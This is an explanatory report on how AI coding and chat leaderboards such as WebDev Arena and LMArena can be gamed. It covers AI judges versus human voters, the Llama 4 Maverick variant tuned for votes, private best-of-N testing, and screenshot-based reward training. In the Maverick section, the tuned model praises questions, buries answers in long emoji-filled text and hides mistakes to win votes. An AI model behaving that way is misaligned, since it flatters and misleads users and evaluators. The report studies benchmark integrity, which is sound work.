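Li and colleagues tested this on 654 pairs of apps from WebDev Arena. They first wrote a tree of yes-or-no checks for each request, covering what the user intended, how the page looked and how it behaved. Two experts with software engineering backgrounds used these checks to label each pair, and agreed 89.7% of the time. The best AI judges, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, matched the experts' labels on 66% of pairs, while people matched them on about 85%.

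The AI judges relied mainly on the code. When the researchers withheld the code and showed only screenshots, agreement with the experts fell by almost nine points for both top judges. When they withheld the screenshots instead, agreement fell by only about one point. Human voters, by contrast, judge mainly by using the app and rarely read its code.

A judge that reads code can see code for a feature, such as a save button, and wrongly conclude that the feature works. In a separate test with 502 cases, Li and colleagues asked whether a user could carry out a given task in an app. Of the tasks that GPT-4.1 approved after reading the code, only 72% worked. An AI agent that clicked through the apps made fewer such mistakes, with 82% of its approvals correct, but it missed about 30% of the tasks that did work.

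In its test of AI judges, BigCodeArena instructed each judge to look above all for an app that implements the requested features "without adding or omitting functionality", but voters had no such rule. The best judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, agreed with the voters 66% of the time when it could see the program's output and 59% of the time when it saw only the code.

Some of the remaining disagreement could come from voters who liked extras that the judge penalized. Some of it must be ordinary error, since AI judges without that rule did no better in Li and colleagues' study. Researchers could test how much extras matter by running the same judge with and without the words about added functionality and seeing which version agrees more with the votes.

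### Stronger models build more and also break less

The hardest problem in all this evidence is that more capable models can write bigger apps and are also less likely to make mistakes in them. Their apps may win votes because they are elaborate, because they work, or both.

A simple count could be misleading. In an invented example, a strong model always writes 1,500 lines and its apps work 95% of the time, while a weak one always writes 600 lines and its apps work 75% of the time. Voters in this example care only whether an app works, and split evenly when both apps work or both fail.

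- The strong model's app works and the weak one's fails in 0.95 × 0.25, or about 24% of battles.
- The reverse happens in 0.75 × 0.05, or about 4%.
- The other 72% or so split evenly, which gives each model about 36%.

The longer app wins 60% of the votes even though no voter cares about length, so its win rate doesn't show that voters prefer longer apps.

In a draft study of demand for language models, the economist Caoui attributes 61% of the average user's welfare gain to improvements in model intelligence. For coding, the figure is 71%. This suggests that coding users benefit mainly from more intelligent models, but it doesn't show how much extra features contribute to a win on a web app leaderboard.

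The regression behind style control can remove part of the problem. It gives each model its own strength, so the weight for length depends on how results change between battles of the same two models. If Claude beats DeepSeek more often when Claude's app is much longer, and less often when the two apps are about the same length, then length, or something that comes with it, is helping Claude win. In the invented example the lengths never vary, so the regression could not separate length from strength. Real models write apps of different lengths for different requests, which makes the comparison possible.

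It would still leave two errors. One overstates voters' preference for elaborate apps, because on some requests a model writes more when it understands the task better, and the analysis attributes the resulting votes to length. The other understates that preference, because longer apps have more ways to fail. Restricting the analysis to pairs in which both apps work would remove much of the second error. Removing the first would require an experiment in which people choose between a working app and a copy of it without the features that nobody asked for.

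In its analysis of the WebDev votes, Arena did not report whether the longer or more feature-rich app tended to win. In a 2026 post on Code Arena's categories, Arena said it planned to break down results by execution success and visual quality.

Outsiders could begin to answer this question with public data, because the 10,501 WebDev Arena votes come with the code of both apps. Li and colleagues' experts judged 138 of their 654 pairs to be ties on the yes-or-no checks. For those pairs, a researcher could see whether the user originally voted for the app with more code. If voters had no preference for elaborate apps, the longer app should win about half of the votes that picked a winner. With a sample of this size, the researcher could detect a strong preference, such as 65% for the longer app, but would probably miss a slight one.

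## What happened with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025?

The best-known case of a company tailoring a model to Arena's voters comes from the text leaderboard, where people vote on chat answers. On 5 April 2025, Meta released two language models, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick, as free downloads. Meta reported in its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick had an Arena score of 1,417. That score put the experimental version in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). The ranking made Meta look like a serious rival to the companies that keep their best models closed.

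The Maverick model that scored 1,417 points on Arena was listed as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, and Meta had not released it. People who downloaded Maverick got a different model.

### How the difference came out

Meta had disclosed part of this. It used the phrase "experimental chat version" in the summary at the top of the announcement and, in smaller print, described that version as "optimized for conversationality", which TechCrunch was the first to report. A careful reader could work out that there were two versions of Maverick. But Meta didn't say that the score might not hold for the free version, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

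Willison, who follows the field closely, told The Verge that Maverick's second place had really impressed him and that he was kicking himself for "not reading the small print". He called the score worthless to him because he couldn't use the model that had earned it.

Several testers soon found that Maverick performed very differently on Arena than on other platforms, even with the system prompt Meta recommended, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the free version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the Arena answers.

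LMArena responded on X two days after the launch, in a statement that Willison (2025) copied to his blog. It said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes, and promised to update its policies and add the downloadable Maverick to the leaderboard.

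By 12 April that version ranked 32nd, and later in the month it ranked 35th. Models in that part of the table often had nearly the same score, so the three-place drop means little. The gap from second place is much harder to explain as noise.

### What the voters were choosing

Surge AI, a company that sells human feedback to AI developers, gave an example in which a user asked the tuned experimental version of Maverick what time it was. The model produced several bulleted options, with bold text and emojis, and never answered the question. A model without a clock can say in one sentence that it doesn't know and that the user should check their phone.

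A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter said the model generally praised the question, then often wrote more than 1,000 words, with jokes, numbered lists and a wacky persona, and reached the answer about 500 words in, if at all. The commenter guessed that this also hid mistakes. A voter who would catch a wrong sum in the first line may miss it in a long response.

These accounts come from critics, so they probably show the style at its worst, and some people would have liked it. FastML's *Llama 4 smells bad* mocks the model for explaining language-model mathematics through family reunions, though a beginner might find that explanation helpful. But The Decoder found the same pattern across the published battles, where answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emojis.

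It is harder to tell whether voters chose the answers because of that style. A writer who went through the battles for Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* was baffled that voters consistently preferred Maverick's verbose and often incorrect answers. But a model in second place wins most of its battles, so Maverick's long answers would win often whatever the voters' reasons.

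The experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth when LMArena applied style control, which adjusts for length and formatting. Both it and xAI's Grok 3 also dropped when LMArena's *Sentiment Control* analysis adjusted for emojis and emotional tone as well, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. In that analysis, answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Between two models, a 64% win rate would mean a lead of about 100 Arena points. As with long answers, some of the cheerful ones may have won because they were better.

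Style control lowered the tuned model by three places, but the released model ranked thirty places below it. Length and formatting, at least as LMArena measures them, therefore probably explain only part of the gap. The rest could come from tone, humour, answers that really were more useful in conversation, or other differences between the two versions.

### Meta's account

Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this was a chat-optimised one that "also performs well on LMArena". Researchers later counted 27 variants that Meta had tested privately on Arena before the launch. In Meta's defence, the model's name included the word "Experimental".

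That defence is weaker because the label was so common. According to FastML, about half the models on the leaderboard were marked "experimental", "preview" or something similar, so a reader who saw the word had little reason to expect that the public model would behave so differently. The figure also makes Meta look less unusual, since other companies' previews may have differed from what they released too, though the label doesn't prove that they did.

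Meta also faced a rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on the questions in standard tests. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran its generative AI work, denied this and said "we would never do that". Even if true, his denial doesn't settle anything about Arena. The site has no fixed list of questions and no answer key, so a developer who wants more votes needs to know what voters like rather than have leaked test questions.

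Users reported uneven quality, which Al-Dahle blamed on outside services that were still setting up the models. Early measurements did have problems, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis raised Scout's score on its index from 36 to 43 after it began to accept a different answer format, but Maverick's rose only from 49 to 50. Set-up problems also can't explain why the two versions wrote in such different styles. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, soon offered a simpler explanation for the gap in rank.

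In a 2025 interview titled *Mark Zuckerberg*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought up Maverick's 35th place. Zuckerberg said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had "no tuning for that at all". This is the most useful evidence in the affair because it comes from the head of the company that did the tuning. But he was explaining away a poor rank, so he had a reason to make the leaderboard sound easy to game.

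Zuckerberg added that optimising too much for such rankings had misled Meta and had not produced the product that people used most or rated best in Meta AI, the company's assistant. He gave no figures, but if he is right, Arena's voters and Meta's users wanted different things from a chatbot.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was blunter in an interview with the *Financial Times*. He said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and the team "used different models for different benchmarks", according to Slashdot's January 2026 summary, *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun was leaving to found his own company and had many other complaints about Meta, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, but he and Zuckerberg broadly agree about the benchmarks.

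Neither of them explained how the tuning worked. In its announcement, Meta described how it post-trained the released Maverick, with a light round of training on example answers, then reinforcement learning on harder prompts, then a light round of training on preferences, but it didn't describe how it post-trained the experimental version. Meta may have used Arena's votes or a reward model, or a much cruder method, such as training on a few thousand chatty answers.

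### How far this carries over to web apps

All of these votes were on chat answers, so Maverick is evidence about web apps only by analogy. The analogy is fairly good for the voters, because in both cases they compare two outputs side by side, usually see the extras before they find the faults, and don't have to rely on the result afterward.

The comparison between chat and apps is weaker on the developer's side. Extras such as emojis take little effort in chat and can't stop an answer from loading, but an extra panel can crash an app and lose the vote. A developer who tunes for votes on apps has to make the additions work, which takes a more capable model as well as a different style. Zuckerberg's team found tuning for chat votes relatively easy in early 2025, but doing the same for apps may have been a good deal harder at that time.

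### What LMArena changed in its rules

The Verge wrote that Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules, but the experimental Maverick seems to have been ineligible for the public leaderboard under the written policy. That policy, last updated in May 2024, limited the leaderboard to models that outsiders could use through downloadable weights, an API (a connection for other companies' software) or a public service (LMSYS, 2024). Developers could test unreleased models under anonymous labels, but LMSYS would share those results with them privately. In its statement, LMArena blamed Meta's interpretation of the policy, but LMArena itself ran the leaderboard and decided what went on it.

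In 2025, LMArena revised its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to be stricter about what counts as public. For example, an API now needed "transparent pricing and documentation". If another company hosted the model, the version had to stay unchanged for as long as it was on the board. LMArena also promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, having previously shared 20% of its vote data. It made some of these changes in response to criticism of its private testing that was separate from the Maverick case. The revised policy still had no explicit rule that a model tested before release must be the same as the one the public gets.

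Such a rule was in place by 30 April 2026, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. It covers models that get a score on Arena shortly before their general release. The developer must:

- let people use the model on Arena directly, outside battles, when the score comes out
- commit publicly to a general release within two weeks
- confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release
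- keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days

If the version Arena tested differs from the public one, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it can test the public version. Arena also marks scores that include pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Under these rules, Meta could not have kept the experimental Maverick's second place without releasing that version.

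Arena doesn't explain how it would show that two versions differ. This was easy with Maverick, because anyone could download the public model and compare its answers. When a company keeps a model on its own servers, outsiders can compare only how the versions behave, and small differences would be easy to miss.

The April text also let a developer choose the system prompt for a public model on Arena, so a developer could ask for a warmer or more elaborate style there without changing the model. The sentence allowing this is gone from a later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which was online in October 2026. That version limits the leaderboard to companies' own foundation models that are available worldwide. Developers may still test several variants in private before choosing one to release.

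The present rules still allow a developer to tune a model for votes, provided that it releases the tuned model, and the minimum period of public access is only 30 days. The version of Maverick that people downloaded in 2025 lacked the jokes and emojis of the version that voters saw. Under the present rules, a model released after winning votes would keep any such habits.

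## How can private testing and vote data raise a model's rank?

The count of 27 private Meta variants comes from Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025). *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared that April, a few weeks after the Llama 4 launch. It argued that Arena let a handful of large companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score, and that Arena gave them far more of its data, which they could use for training.

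*The Leaderboard Illusion* has several authors who work at Cohere, an AI company whose own models compete on Arena. In November 2024 they asked Arena why Aya Expanse, an open Cohere model, appeared in so few battles, and in those talks they learned that some companies were testing several versions at once. The paper discloses this history, and its other authors come from Princeton, Stanford, MIT and other institutions. It later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, with an abstract that keeps the count of 27 but attributes it to "one provider" without naming Meta.

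### How the researchers found the private models

Singh and colleagues gathered records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the records came from Arena's own releases, which leave out battles with private models. To find those models, the team ran a script on the site from January to March 2025 and collected 5,864 battles, about 150 a day. In each battle, the script sent both models the prompt "Who are you?" and recorded the company named in each reply. Arena discards votes from battles in which a reply reveals a model's identity, so the script should not have affected the rankings.

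The team found 27 private models from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon on the chat board. Meta had 16 more on the vision board, where people ask about images. The team found none from academic labs.

Asking a model who made it is an imperfect way to identify its maker. Six of Arena's own experimental systems named OpenAI or Google, and the researchers could not identify 14 other models. The paper also dates all 27 Meta models to March, although its tables show two of them in battles in February. Still, 14 of the 27 named Meta as their maker more than 20 times each, and Arena did not dispute the count in its published reply.

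The scraping covered the weeks before Meta's launch, so it may understate private testing by companies that released fewer models in that period. Private testing was common. In a post for its second anniversary, LMArena counted more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

### The best of ten scores

A developer who tests ten versions and publishes the top score will usually get a higher score than one who tests a single version. This is true even if the ten versions are identical, because each score depends partly on which votes happened to come in. If the scores follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), the expected result is:

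**Expected best score = average score + *c* × spread**

The spread is the standard deviation of the scores, and *c* depends only on the number of versions. The value of *c* is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for twenty, about 2 for 27 and 2.25 for fifty, so most of the benefit comes from the first ten or so.

The formula depends on how much scores vary by chance. Singh and colleagues calculate that chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. With 1,200 votes for each version, the standard deviation is 10 points, so the best of ten identical versions would score about 15 points above the average. With 3,000 votes each, the standard deviation is 6.3 points, and the best version would score about 10 points above the average.

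The paper's best-known figure is much larger. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by roughly 100 points. Dividing 100 by 1.54 gives a spread of about 65 points, more than six times what chance would produce at 1,200 votes. Nearly all of the simulated gain must therefore come from assuming that voters really like some variants more than others.

Arena made this objection in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, arguing that the researchers had chosen the spread themselves and that this choice determined the result. The revised paper separates chance from real differences and gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, which implies a spread of about 27 points. Its summary box still gives the gain of 100 points from ten variants, but with a spread of 27 points, ten variants would gain only about 42 points.

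The table below splits the expected gain from picking the best of ten versions into two parts, assuming chance adds a spread of 10 points to each score.

| Real spread between versions | Expected gain | Part from a better-liked version | Part from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 10 points | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| 30 points | 49 | 44 | 5 |
| 65 points | 101 | 99 | 2 |

A large gain from private testing is therefore mostly real, meaning the chosen version would keep winning more votes. Luck can account for only a small gain, which fades as new votes come in. If Arena pools 3,000 lucky votes from before release with 3,000 new ones, the part of the score due to luck falls by half. After 9,000 new votes, it falls to a quarter of its original size.

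Arena and Singh and colleagues give similar estimates of how much luck can add to a score. Arena simulated 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each and found a bonus of about 11 points. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 points for the same case, but their approximation overestimates the bonus, and using 2.25 for *c* gives 14. By the same calculation, luck alone would have added about 13 points for a company with 27 identical versions. That could move a model up a few places, but it could hardly explain the thirty-place gap between the two versions of Maverick.

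### Is it a problem if the chosen version really is better liked?

Arena argues that real differences between versions are not a problem, because helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. It also welcomes the influence on training, writing in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if private tests and data help models suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing".

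This defence works if the version that wins the most votes is also the best one to use. Singh and colleagues point out that developers often finish with several candidates of similar overall quality, each stronger on different tasks. Developers can then release the one with a clear lead on Arena, and that choice favours whatever Arena's voters reward.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the elaborateness of a model version's answers has a correlation of 0.5 with its Arena score. The top scorer among ten versions would then be, on average, 0.5 × 1.54 = 0.77 standard deviations more elaborate than a typical version, and about 78% of versions would be plainer than that. If a developer chooses by score each time it makes a new model, its models can drift towards what voters like, even if it never trains on votes or knows that voters like elaborate answers.

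### Two live tests

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing themselves. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model that handles images and text, without telling Arena they were identical. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena replied that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the scores are consistent with a single underlying strength. This is correct, since two identical models with intervals of roughly ±21 points will differ by about 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is not unusual. But the researchers' argument doesn't require the copies to differ. A company that is free to discard the lower score keeps the higher one, even if the difference is due to chance, and readers of the leaderboard see a model five places higher than an identical copy.

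The second test used two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere had rated as candidates for release in internal tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did like one version more than the other. The evidence is still thin because it comes from one pair of models and the team presents the scores as the extremes it observed.

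Even so, the second test is better evidence of ordinary practice than the first, because companies rarely have a reason to submit identical copies. A gap of this size between two finalists suggests that real spreads of tens of points are plausible.

### More battles bring more data

The study's second criticism is that Arena shows some companies' models more often than others. In the scraped sample, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of a day's battles, while the highest daily share for a model from Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%. Google's peak came from a private model code-named "enigma", which appeared in 52 of 152 battles on 31 January 2025.

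These peaks exaggerate the difference. Each comes from 100 to about 200 battles on one day, so the readings are noisy. The highest of many noisy readings is too high, just as the best of many scores is, and a company with more models and more days in the sample gets more chances at a high reading.

Totals over the whole period are more reliable. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (free to download, often under a restrictive licence) shared 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%.

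In its reply, Arena objected that the study put open models at 8.8% when official statistics showed 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because Arena's figure includes open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, which the study counted separately. The study's two groups add up to 38.6%. Arena also said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience.

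Extra battles make a model's score more precise but don't directly raise it. They help a developer by supplying prompts. A company that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt Arena sends it. If another company hosted the model, the developer usually had to rely on public data or ask Arena for a 20% sample. Testing more private versions also brings in more prompts. When Cohere went from one private version to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

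Prompts without votes show what people ask but not which answer won. They are still useful for preparing a model because prompts recur. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. Removing duplicates within each month cut the sample by about 20% on average.

Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, also warned that developers with access to Arena's prompts could train on them. They wrote, as an anecdote, that Google had used LMSYS chats to raise the score of Gemma, its family of open-weight models, but they did not measure the effect.

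### Does training on Arena data help?

Singh and colleagues tested this with a model that is the base for some of Cohere's Command models and has 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They trained three copies on example answers for the same number of steps. Arena data made up none of the first copy's examples, 30% of the second's and 70% of the third's. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, maths, code and text in several languages.

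They then ran the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that Arena selected from its users' requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and chose the better. To check performance elsewhere, the team used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU |
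|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, and most of the improvement came with the first 30%. If human voters chose as GPT-4o did, that increase against the same opponent would add about 200 Arena points, far more than luck could add through private testing. MMLU scores fell slightly in both copies with Arena data, but fell less with 70% than with 30%, so they show no steady trend.

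Arena disputes that the experiment shows a gain on its leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes. The researchers answer that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation comes from models trained in many different ways, and it could be weaker for a model trained on Arena data, whose scores might rise more with the AI judge than with human voters.

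The comparison with MMLU is also limited because MMLU tests knowledge, which a short round of training on example answers can't be expected to improve much, and doesn't test whether an answer is useful or concise. The Arena examples might have been better training for open-ended requests than Cohere's other data. The team would have needed people outside Arena to judge the model's answers on their own tasks to tell whether it had improved generally or had been tuned to Arena voters' preferences.

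The experiment makes it likely that training on Arena-like data can raise results on Arena-like prompts by a lot, even with little effort. The team trained only three copies and did not search for the best settings. But the experiment can't show how many companies trained on such data. The researchers say this is "likely" happening, but they infer that from the incentives.

### Was private testing secret or unfair?

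Singh and colleagues called private testing an "unstated policy" for preferred companies. Arena pointed to its written policy of 1 March 2024, which described anonymous tests of unreleased models (LMSYS, 2024). But Arena also promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants. So the 2024 policy disclosed private testing, but apparently not that a company could enter many versions and choose among them.

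Arena responded to concerns about fairness by saying that any developer can submit as many models as Arena has room for, and that large labs submit more because they make more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But some of those nine were part of the researchers' own experiment. The offer also helps only developers who know about it, and Cohere, which had competed on Arena since March 2024, did not learn of private testing until that November.

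Arena's main defence is that it publishes scores only for models the public can use. This prevents a model that nobody can try from topping the leaderboard, but it doesn't prevent selection, because the developer still decides which of its tested models to release, and the other scores remain private.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. By late October 2026, Arena had followed one of them in full and another in part.

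| Recommendation | Arena's practice |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested, with no withdrawals | No. Arena gives private results to the developer, who may withdraw a model during the test |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No. Developers may test several, as far as Arena's capacity allows |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the scores, without favouring large companies | Partly. Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments |
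| Retire equal shares of open and closed models | No. Arena keeps wide discretion over retirement |
| List every retired model | Yes, since June 2025 |

The last two recommendations address a finding that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. If people's requests change after a model disappears, it may no longer be fair to compare its old results with those of newer models.

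Arena made two further changes that affect the scores. Since July 2025, it has given battles between frequently appearing models less weight in the ranking. In September 2025, it introduced a "preliminary" label for models it had tested before their release. In its reply to the study, Arena had planned to use such a label only when a company tested more than ten versions in parallel, and had promised to keep it until 2,000 fresh votes came in. The label it adopted covers any model that was tested anonymously, but the policy requires only "enough" fresh votes to remove it.

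The label deals with luck, since fresh votes correct a lucky score. It leaves real selection alone, and so do the other rules.

Arena's latest policy requires every battle to include at least one public model and at least 20% of battles to have two, so up to 80% of battles could involve an unreleased model. Arena still shares conversations from these tests with developers "to help them improve their models". The mid-2025 policy capped the developer's sample at 20% of the votes, but the current policy gives no figure.

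### How much of this applies to web apps?

Singh and colleagues did not measure private testing on WebDev Arena. They counted private versions on the chat and vision boards, and they trained their copies for chat. Code Arena didn't exist yet. Nobody outside the companies knows how many private versions have been tested on the web board.

The rules and arithmetic are the same, however. In January 2026, an OpenAI model on Code Arena had 1,647 votes and an interval of ±17 points, which implies a standard error of about 8.7 points. That is almost exactly what the study's formula for chance variation predicts. The best of ten identical models with that many votes would gain about 13 points from luck. This would have been enough to swap second and third place, which were two points apart, but probably not to overcome the leader's 30-point advantage.

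How much a company's versions differ on web apps is unknown, but small changes can affect scores substantially. When Arena's team dropped its fixed answer format on WebDev Arena, one Gemini model gained 89 points without any new training. Versions with different training could plausibly also be tens of points apart, in which case a company could gain substantially by testing several and releasing the best.

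Prompt data may also help developers more on the web board than in chat. Removing duplicates from WebDev Arena cut the votes by about 40%, and thousands of users clicked the same few sample prompts. A developer who had seen those prompts, which included a WhatsApp clone and a chess game, could have practised on them. Requests on Code Arena are longer and probably repeat less, so this advantage may have shrunk.

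Arena can remove early votes from a model's web score. In July 2026 it recalculated the Code Arena score of Claude Fable 5, which had joined the board a month earlier, using only votes from 1 July onward. Arena gave no reason in its changelog. Doing the same for every privately tested model would immediately remove the part of each score that came from lucky early votes, but a version that won its private test by building richer apps would keep that advantage in the new votes.

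## Have developers trained models to win web app votes?

A company can move up a leaderboard by testing several versions of a model and releasing the best one, without training on votes. Advertising a rank is weak evidence that a company trained for votes, because it shows only that the company cares about the leaderboard. The evidence is stronger if the company chose training data to improve its rank or trained on the votes themselves, which teaches the model to produce what voters prefer.

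Companies advertise their web rankings, and a 2025 press report describes one of them buying data to raise its rank. Published training methods for web code mostly use an AI judge's opinion of a screenshot as a substitute for votes. Arena has shown with image models that training on the votes themselves also works.

### Google's 147 points

On 6 May 2025 Google released an update of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, two weeks earlier than planned. Google's *Build rich, interactive web apps with an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro* put the new version first on WebDev Arena, 147 points above the version it replaced. At that distance, the new version would win about 70% of battles against the old one. (9to5Google's report, Li's *Google announces Gemini 2.5 Pro (I/O Edition) with coding upgrades*, gives 147 points as the lead over the previous number one. But it also puts the old Gemini in second place, so the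 lead over the previous number one must have been smaller.)

Google used the rank to promote the model to programmers. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Kilpatrick (2025) reported the ranking and then immediately said that Gemini powers the coding agent in Cursor, a popular code editor. He also wrote that the model has "a real taste for aesthetic web development" by default, and pointed to the animations and button hover effects in a dictation app it had built. He added that users can still steer the model, so they can change this richer default style.

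A second update followed in June, and Google again led with its Arena scores. Subtracting the gains it announced gives rough scores for the earlier versions:

| Test | March version | May version | June version |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebDev Arena | about 1,261 | about 1,408 | 1,443 |
| Arena's text leaderboard | not given | about 1,446 | 1,470 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming problems) | 70.4% | 75.6% | not given |

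Every comparison in these announcements shows a rise. Companies use launch posts to share good news, so the posts are poor evidence that nothing got worse.

In May, Google said it had reduced errors in function calling, which is how a model hands a job to other software, and made the model more reliable at calling functions when it should. In June, it said it had responded to feedback on the previous release by improving the model's "style and structure". Some users evidently disliked how that previous release wrote, even though it had just gained 147 points with web voters. Google didn't say whether they meant its code or its chat answers.

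The May gain could have come from better programming, a more attractive style or both. LiveCodeBench doesn't score appearance, so the rise there suggests that the model also got better at programming in general. But fewer broken apps alone would hardly explain a gain of 147 points, which corresponds to winning about 70% of votes against the original version. If voters cared only about whether an app worked, and split evenly when both apps worked or both failed, the new version's share of votes would be 50% plus half the difference between the two success rates. To win 70%, its apps would have to work 40 percentage points more often, say 95% of the time against 55%. That would be a huge improvement for an update released about six weeks after the original, so voters probably also liked how the new apps looked or what they could do.

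Even so, the jump doesn't show that Google trained for Arena. Many paying customers want attractive web apps too, and a company that trained only to please those customers could have got the same result. Google's posts show that it wanted better web apps and was proud of the rank, but they don't describe the data or rewards it used in training.

Whatever Google changed also reached people who weren't building web apps, because Google automatically switched developers who had asked for the March version by name to the May version.

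### The xAI contractors

The most specific report of a company buying data for the web leaderboard concerns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to AI CERTs' *Grok 3 Overtakes Coding Leaderboards Amid Benchmark Scrutiny*, Business Insider reported in July 2025 on contractor projects that aimed to raise the coding rank of xAI's Grok 3. The contractors allegedly worked through Outlier, the data company Scale AI's platform for freelancers, and produced prompts that mirrored the tasks on WebDev Arena.

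AI CERTs sells professional certificates, and its article is a weak source for the details. For example, it wrongly says that Arena's scoring gives recent battles extra weight, a feature of the Elo system that Arena stopped using in 2023. It also doesn't specify whether the contractors wrote example answers, compared apps or only supplied requests.

That matters because these are different kinds of training. A contractor who repairs a broken chess game gives the model an example of a working one, which would help anyone who wants a chess game. If contractors instead pick the app they expect Arena's voters to prefer, the model learns the voters' taste, including any liking for decoration.

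Arena's chief executive argued that collecting data through contractors is a normal part of developing a model. Critics called the practice "hillclimbing", meaning making repeated small changes to a model to raise one score. Sara Hooker, who co-wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion*, was more concerned with the incentives, which she warned can distort progress when companies choose what to work on based on a leaderboard's prestige.

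The chief executive's argument is reasonable, because a company that finds its model is bad at web apps should buy data on them. But the repeated sample prompts made WebDev Arena unusually easy to practise for, and training on close copies of them could have raised a model's rank more than it improved the model for other users.

Grok 3 fell from fourth place to seventh when Arena's team removed duplicate prompts. That could be a sign that its developer trained it to win votes, but the gap was small enough that chance could explain it just as well.

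Grok could also have picked up a style that web voters like without anyone at xAI thinking about Arena. xAI spent months training its coding models on outputs from Anthropic's Claude, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, which cites The Information. Claude models have often led the web leaderboard. A model that learns to write code like Claude's will tend to build similar apps, including whatever voters liked about them.

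### How to train a model on the look of a page

Developers usually reward coding models by running their code and checking the result. That works for a sorting program, but an ugly web page can pass every test. So since 2025, several teams have opened each page in a browser and had an AI model score a screenshot of it.

A clear example is the method of Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback*, a paper from Microsoft Research Asia. The team trained two small open models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, to write better-looking web pages:

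1. The team generated about 200,000 requests for web pages. GPT-5 and a large Qwen model each wrote a page for every request, GPT-5 scored both from screenshots, and the team kept the page with the higher score. The small models then learned to imitate these pages, along with 158,000 examples of code for charts.
2. For each of about 20,000 new requests, the model in training wrote eight different pages.
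3. A program checked the HTML of each page for basic errors. GPT-5 scored a screenshot of the whole page, and an agent running on GPT-4o tried up to three buttons or other controls.
4. The team added up the three results, with most of the weight on the screenshot.
5. The training algorithm compared each page's total with the average for its group of eight. It made the model more likely to write pages like the above-average ones, and less likely to write pages like the rest.

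The total in the fourth step is:

**Reward = 0.1 × valid code + 0.8 × screenshot score + 0.1 × working controls**

GPT-5 awarded up to 40 points for matching the request, 30 for looks and readability, and 30 for structure. According to the paper, the score for visual elements measures how well a page uses modern features such as lighting, transparency and gradients. GPT-5's judging instructions included no explicit penalty for unrequested features.

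An invented example shows what the weights do, assuming that each of the three scores runs from 0 to 1. Two pages answer the same request, and both have valid code:

| Page | Screenshot score | Controls that work | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.70 | 3 of 3 | 0.76 |
| Rich | 0.85 | 1 of 3 | 0.81 |

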